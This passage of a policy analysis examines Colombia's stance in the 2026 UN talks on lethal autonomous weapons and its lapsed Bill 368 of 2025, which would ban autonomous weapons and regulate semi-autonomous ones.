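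The ICRC wanted that limit restored for "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. Other targets can change status. A civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning, for example, may no longer be a military objective by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC also asked again for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers.

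In March, Pakistan had warned against a repeat of 2023, when delegates sat past one in the morning and cut almost everything from the report. This time they kept more of the text, but the session again ran late. The chair stopped the clock on Friday 4 September, and the GGE adopted its report early on Saturday. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the weaker text to certain states, including Russia and the United States.

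| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable law | International law, humanitarian law in particular | Law of armed conflict only |
| Stages covered | Design, development and use | No reference to design or development |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Technical requirements | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable (July 2026) | No reference |
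| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Ban on their use | Weaker language, according to Brazil |

The delegates disagreed about whether the two-tier approach had survived. France and Spain said it had, while Cuba regretted its loss. France and Spain seem right about the form, because the report still contains both prohibitions and regulations. Cuba's complaint makes sense if the prohibitions now add little to existing law.

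### What Colombia asked for in September 2026

On 8 September, after the change of government in Bogotá, Colombia said that the text lacked the ambition many delegations had hoped for but that the GGE had fulfilled its mandate. It asked the Review Conference to give the group "a mandate for negotiations for an instrument on this issue" and said the work should stay within the CCW and build on the report.

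This is the clearest request for negotiations that Colombia is known to have made in its own name since 2018. It went well beyond the position of Russia and India, which wanted the GGE to go on discussing the subject. Yet Colombia did not call for a "legally binding" instrument, a protocol or any prohibition. Brazil asked for a legally binding protocol, Panama and Cuba for a protocol, and Mexico for an instrument with prohibitions and clear regulations. The omission may mean little, since the statement was short and survives only as a machine transcript, and Colombia had also signed more explicit texts. But the statement by itself shows only that Colombia wanted negotiations, not whether it would have accepted a non-binding result.

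Colombia was firmer on the choice of forum than its record in New York suggests, but it did not go as far as South Africa, which warned against moving the talks out of the CCW.

Colombia made one very specific request. It wanted future work to rest also on the "interpretative declarations" about the definition that the chair had read out on 4 September. In den Bosch had recorded two main understandings, according to the United Nations transcript:

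- What matters is what a system is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended and whatever its main function is. A government could not exempt a weapon by calling its autonomous mode secondary.
- The definition makes an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets", but only if military personnel have picked out the group themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If they give the weapon a category, say all trucks on a certain road, and leave it to choose among them, it still counts as autonomous.

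Both understandings keep the definition wide. With a narrow one, states could have declared many of their weapons exempt from any later treaty, however strict its rules. The definition is the only part of the text on which Colombia's own view is known, and Colombia supported broad coverage.

### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went to the Review Conference with a proposal to open negotiations, the Associated Press reported. Colombia was not among them, although it had asked for nearly the same thing in September.

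When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia objected to the participation of observers, particularly the European Union, before delegates had adopted an agenda, and the states had to continue informally. Teletica's *Países abren la vía a un pacto de regulación mundial* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes the last night. Delegates crowded around the Russian representative during what was meant to be a short break, and fifteen of them later withdrew to a staircase to talk quietly.

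On Saturday 21 November, a day late, the states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said some countries had refused the word "negotiate" but could accept "elaborate". Teletica reported that 128 states took part, which is the CCW's full membership, while the Associated Press wrote only of "scores of countries".

Thöni presented the decision as the start of work on an international instrument. The talks would have to settle which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they could regulate. Stop Killer Robots called the decision a watered-down mandate that does not really lead towards a binding treaty. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch found it disappointing because it lacked the urgent steps needed to agree on new rules while the technology advances rapidly.

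Thöni can point to a real change in the mandate, which was to formulate elements of an instrument and is now to produce the instrument itself. But the campaigners' reading is better on the point that mattered most to them, because the states did not commit to binding rules. Under the consensus rule, any government that would not accept the word "negotiate" in 2026 can also reject the result in 2028.

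The result was not a surprise. According to ThePrint, In den Bosch had said in March that states would realistically miss Guterres's 2026 deadline for a treaty. In September Panama had suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members call a conference to consider a new protocol. Supporters of negotiations had that majority on paper, but it is unclear whether anyone tried to use it.

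There is no known Colombian statement from the conference. The conference decided by consensus, so Colombia evidently did not block the decision. It is unknown whether Colombia saw "elaborate" as an acceptable substitute for the negotiating mandate it had requested.

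## Colombia's own bill on autonomous weapons and the change of government in 2026

Colombia has no law on autonomous weapons. The closest it has come is Bill 368 of 2025, which would ban them on Colombian territory and regulate semi-autonomous ones. Members of Congress, not the government, proposed the bill, and it probably lapsed in June 2026 without a debate.

### How the bill came about

An earlier version, Bill 436 of 2024, also lapsed. Officials from the defence and foreign ministries discussed it with academics and campaigners on 20 March 2025. The sponsors of the new bill summarised that discussion in Gaceta del Congreso's *Proyecto de Ley número 294 de 2025 Cámara* (2025), an issue of the congressional gazette that opens with an unrelated bill. The summary is second-hand, but it is one of the few sources on what Colombian officials think about these weapons.

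Julián Camilo Silva Sánchez, who coordinates disarmament work at the foreign ministry, said there was a legal gap both in Colombia and internationally. That suggests the defence ministry had no published rule on human control at the time. He mentioned that Colombia belongs to a "G16" that wants international rules, presumably the 16 states behind the joint reply of May 2024. He also cited these systems' potential in fighting drug trafficking as a reason to consider regulating them. It is unclear whether he meant fully autonomous weapons.

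Olguer Morales Valenzuela of the defence ministry asked for specific rules on semi-autonomous weapons, and the new bill includes them. Captain Ingrid Ochoa Riscanevo of the air force also favoured regulation, but she said that meaningful human control might not be militarily indispensable in some settings. Her remark, made in a technical discussion, was not air force policy, but it differs sharply from the texts that Colombia's diplomats have endorsed, which require meaningful human control.

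Nine representatives, among them Alejandro Toro and Carmen Ramírez Boscán, filed Bill 368 on 24 September 2025. The House committee on foreign affairs and defence then chose Toro as one of two rapporteurs. Their November report recommended approval and left the articles essentially unchanged (Gaceta del Congreso, *Informe de ponencia positiva para primer debate Proyecto de Ley número 279*, 2025).

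The sponsors justified the bill partly by citing Colombia's record abroad, which they overstated. They wrote that Colombia had "actively led" the 2023 regional conference, although Costa Rica convened it. They also wrote that the GGE had a mandate to propose a legally binding instrument, but the mandate left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

### What the bill would prohibit and allow

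The bill defines a lethal autonomous weapons system as one that, once activated, can select, identify and attack military targets without human intervention or approval. Article 7 would forbid anyone, public or private, to design, develop, manufacture, acquire, possess, store, deploy, transfer or use such a system in Colombia. It would allow no exceptions, whereas the Geneva rolling text would have permitted a small stock for training and countermeasures.

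The bill would add these weapons to the Penal Code article on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Offenders would face 8 to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to 30,000 monthly minimum wages. The crime would cover manufacture, import, trafficking, possession and use, but not design or development, so an engineer who only designed such a weapon would breach Article 7 without clearly committing this crime.

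A semi-autonomous weapon, under the bill, automates some steps but needs a person to play a significant part in selecting, confirming and approving the target. Only the armed forces and the police could have such weapons, and they could not use them:

- in areas where mainly civilians live;
- where the presence of many civilians or of critical civilian infrastructure makes it impossible to protect civilians reasonably;
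- in ordinary policing or other non-military operations;
- in peacetime.

These limits would be hard to apply in a country with an internal armed conflict. The bill does not define when Colombia would count as at peace. It also reserves the weapons for the armed forces and the police but bars them from ordinary police work, which may exclude much of the anti-drug use Silva Sánchez had in mind.

Before the forces could use any semi-autonomous weapon, the defence ministry would have to check its technical limits, its compliance with humanitarian law and any discriminatory bias in its programming, then register and certify it. The ministry would report to Congress each year, including on incidents. The government would have 12 months from the law taking effect to issue detailed regulations on permitted targets, areas of use, the length of operations, training and the chain of command. Developers,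 operators, supervisors and commanders could all be liable for failures or misuse.

### A stricter line than the two-tier approach

The bill bans all autonomous weapons and regulates weapons that are only partly autonomous. Toro's slogan for it, "prohibit the unacceptable and regulate the inevitable", sounds like the two-tier approach that Colombia supports abroad, but that approach would ban only some autonomous weapons.

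The difference matters most for supervised weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves while a person watches and can stop them. Captain Ochoa had described this category to the sponsors in March 2025, but they did not define it.

| How the weapon works | Bill 368 | Joint reply that Colombia endorsed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks only after a person approves the target | Rules | Outside its scope |
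| Attacks by itself, but a person supervises and can stop it | Unclear | Rules, if human control is meaningful |
| Attacks by itself and nobody can intervene | Ban | Ban |

A supervised weapon does not fit the bill's definition of a semi-autonomous one, because nobody has to approve the target. It may not fit the definition of an autonomous one either, because a person can intervene. A court could read the text either way, which is a serious defect in a law that carries prison sentences.

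The reference to "military targets" is another problem. Read literally, the definition excludes a machine built to attack people who are not military targets, such as one a private security firm might use against intruders. The sponsors surely did not intend this, since they meant the ban to cover private actors.

Both defects look fixable. The bill's range of forbidden activities, from design to transfer, is at least as broad as that in the 2024 joint reply. The bill would also turn the reply's demands for predictable and explainable weapons into conditions for semi-autonomous weapons.

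### Whether to legislate before there is a treaty

On 11 May 2026, a working group on AI regulation run by the Universidad de los Andes and the Universidad Externado discussed the bill in Bogotá. It met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what participants said but not who said it. *Décimotercera Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor sobre Regulación de Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia* (Gutiérrez, 2026) summarises the discussion and names the organisers and invited speakers, but not the other participants whose comments it includes. Gutiérrez drafted it with an AI model and checked it against the transcript.

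Toro argued that because Colombia had already banned anti-personnel mines, which someone has to set off physically, it had even more reason to ban machines that can decide to kill. He did not expect governments or technology companies to restrain themselves, and saw legislatures and civil society as the only effective check. Lutiana Valadares Fernandes Barbosa, a Brazilian public defender and researcher at Georgetown University, called the bill the most advanced proposal in Latin America and thought passing it could advance the regional debate.

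Several participants worried that a ban would put Colombia at a disadvantage if its neighbours or illegal armed groups obtained the weapons anyway. Some mentioned a possible conflict with Peru. Toro replied that someone has to take the first step, and that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, though imperfect, had set a useful limit. But that treaty places obligations on many states at once, while Bill 368 would bind only people in Colombia, so the comparison is a better argument for an international treaty than for a national law.

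The armed groups are the more immediate concern. According to the Gaceta del Congreso, Jesús Eduardo Sanabria Moyano of the Universidad Militar Nueva Granada told the round table in March 2025 that the groups were already launching drones with explosives indiscriminately. He cited the death of a child in Cauca in 2024 and said that by 2025 the groups were recruiting electronics and software engineers. He called their automation archaic, so the drones were not yet autonomous weapons.

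A ban is unlikely to deter groups that already ignore the law, though it would give prosecutors a charge against anyone who supplied them. It would hamper the armed forces if they needed an automatic defence against drones. Article 7 could rule out such a defence if no person approved each shot. *Sistemas de armas autónomas letales* (Marín Tovar and Ramírez Sanguino, 2022), an academic article by two air force authors, quotes the ICRC's observation that some defensive weapons already intercept missiles and rockets autonomously. It counts autonomous weapons among the means that a commander may use to protect troops and bases.

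This is a good argument for an exception for systems that fire only at incoming munitions and drones, but not for having no law. Marín Tovar and Ramírez Sanguino themselves concluded from the UN debate that states need national rules as well as international ones. A treaty could also take a long time, because any country can block a binding text in Geneva.

Participants at one of the working group's discussion tables favoured combining national and international rules, since the technology crosses borders. They wanted a national regulator outside the defence ministry. Other participants pointed out that under the bill the ministry would be both the regulator and a likely user of the weapons. A team from the Pontificia Universidad Javeriana had drafted an alternative with an independent commission that would include academics and civil society, but had entered it in an academic competition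 rather than filing it in Congress.

Participants found other weaknesses in the bill, as Gutiérrez reports:

- Humanitarian law does not divide territory into civilian and military zones, so the ban on use in "civilian zones" might lead to a successful constitutional challenge.
- An operator who does not understand the system may simply approve whatever the software suggests, and then carry all the responsibility.
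- Civilian companies could develop or import software that profiles and targets people without anyone calling it a weapon.

The point about operators matters most for Colombia's position abroad. A person can approve every target, as the bill requires, and still exercise no real judgement. The bill does require certified training for commanders and defines meaningful human control as a real ability to intervene or cancel. Participants wanted the government to go further and require that ability in its purchase contracts, so that a supplier would be liable if the system did not allow a person to stop it.

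### The general AI bill and the national AI policy

The government had a separate, general bill on AI, number 043 of 2025 in the Senate and 324 in the House. Minister Yesenia Olaya submitted it on 28 July 2025, and El Cronista's *Cambian las escuelas* reported that it had cross-party support. It is unclear whether the bill contains any provision on weapons.

Valadares asked the working group whether autonomous weapons belonged in a general AI law, and said that experience in other countries favoured a separate law. The European Union's AI Act excludes military uses. But Brazil's general AI bill would ban autonomous weapons, so Colombia could in principle have used its own general AI bill to ban them too.

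It is also unclear whether CONPES 4144, the national AI policy of 2025, mentions weapons. Sandra Ortiz of the Universidad Externado told the May meeting only that Colombia still had to coordinate the policy with the various bills.

### What happened to the bill and what the new government has said

Colombian bills generally lapse if they have not passed a first debate by 20 June, when the legislative year ends. Toro warned the working group that the general AI bill could lapse this way. Bill 368 faced the same deadline and evidently had not had its first debate either, because he was still inviting the group to a hearing on it and promising amendments. He blamed the delay on more urgent problems such as infrastructure, legislators' limited knowledge of AI, and their belief that the danger was remote.

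The committee met on 16 June, four days before the deadline, with Toro as president and Ramírez Boscán as vice-president, according to Gaceta del Congreso's *Acta número 26 de 2026* (2026). Both had sponsored the bill, which the committee had to debate. There is no confirmation that the debate took place, and the bill most likely lapsed.

No new version of the autonomous weapons bill is known from the Congress that took office in July 2026. On 22 July, one of its members filed *Proyecto de Ley número 088 de 2026 Cámara* (Gaceta del Congreso, 2026), a bill to regulate the use of unmanned aircraft throughout the country. This is a separate issue from autonomy, since most drones have a human pilot.

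Toro belongs to the Pacto Histórico, the political movement of Gustavo Petro, who was president until August 2026. The bill still did not become government policy. The defence and foreign ministries had offered advice on the earlier version, but no known record shows that either endorsed the 2025 text.

The delegation's request for negotiations in Geneva on 8 September is the only known statement on autonomous weapons from the government that took office in August. Colombia therefore still supports talks under the new president, but the delegation did not mention a national law. The new president and ministers are not known to have said whether they would support a bill like Toro's or how autonomous weapons fit into their policy on disarmament treaties and military cooperation with the United States.
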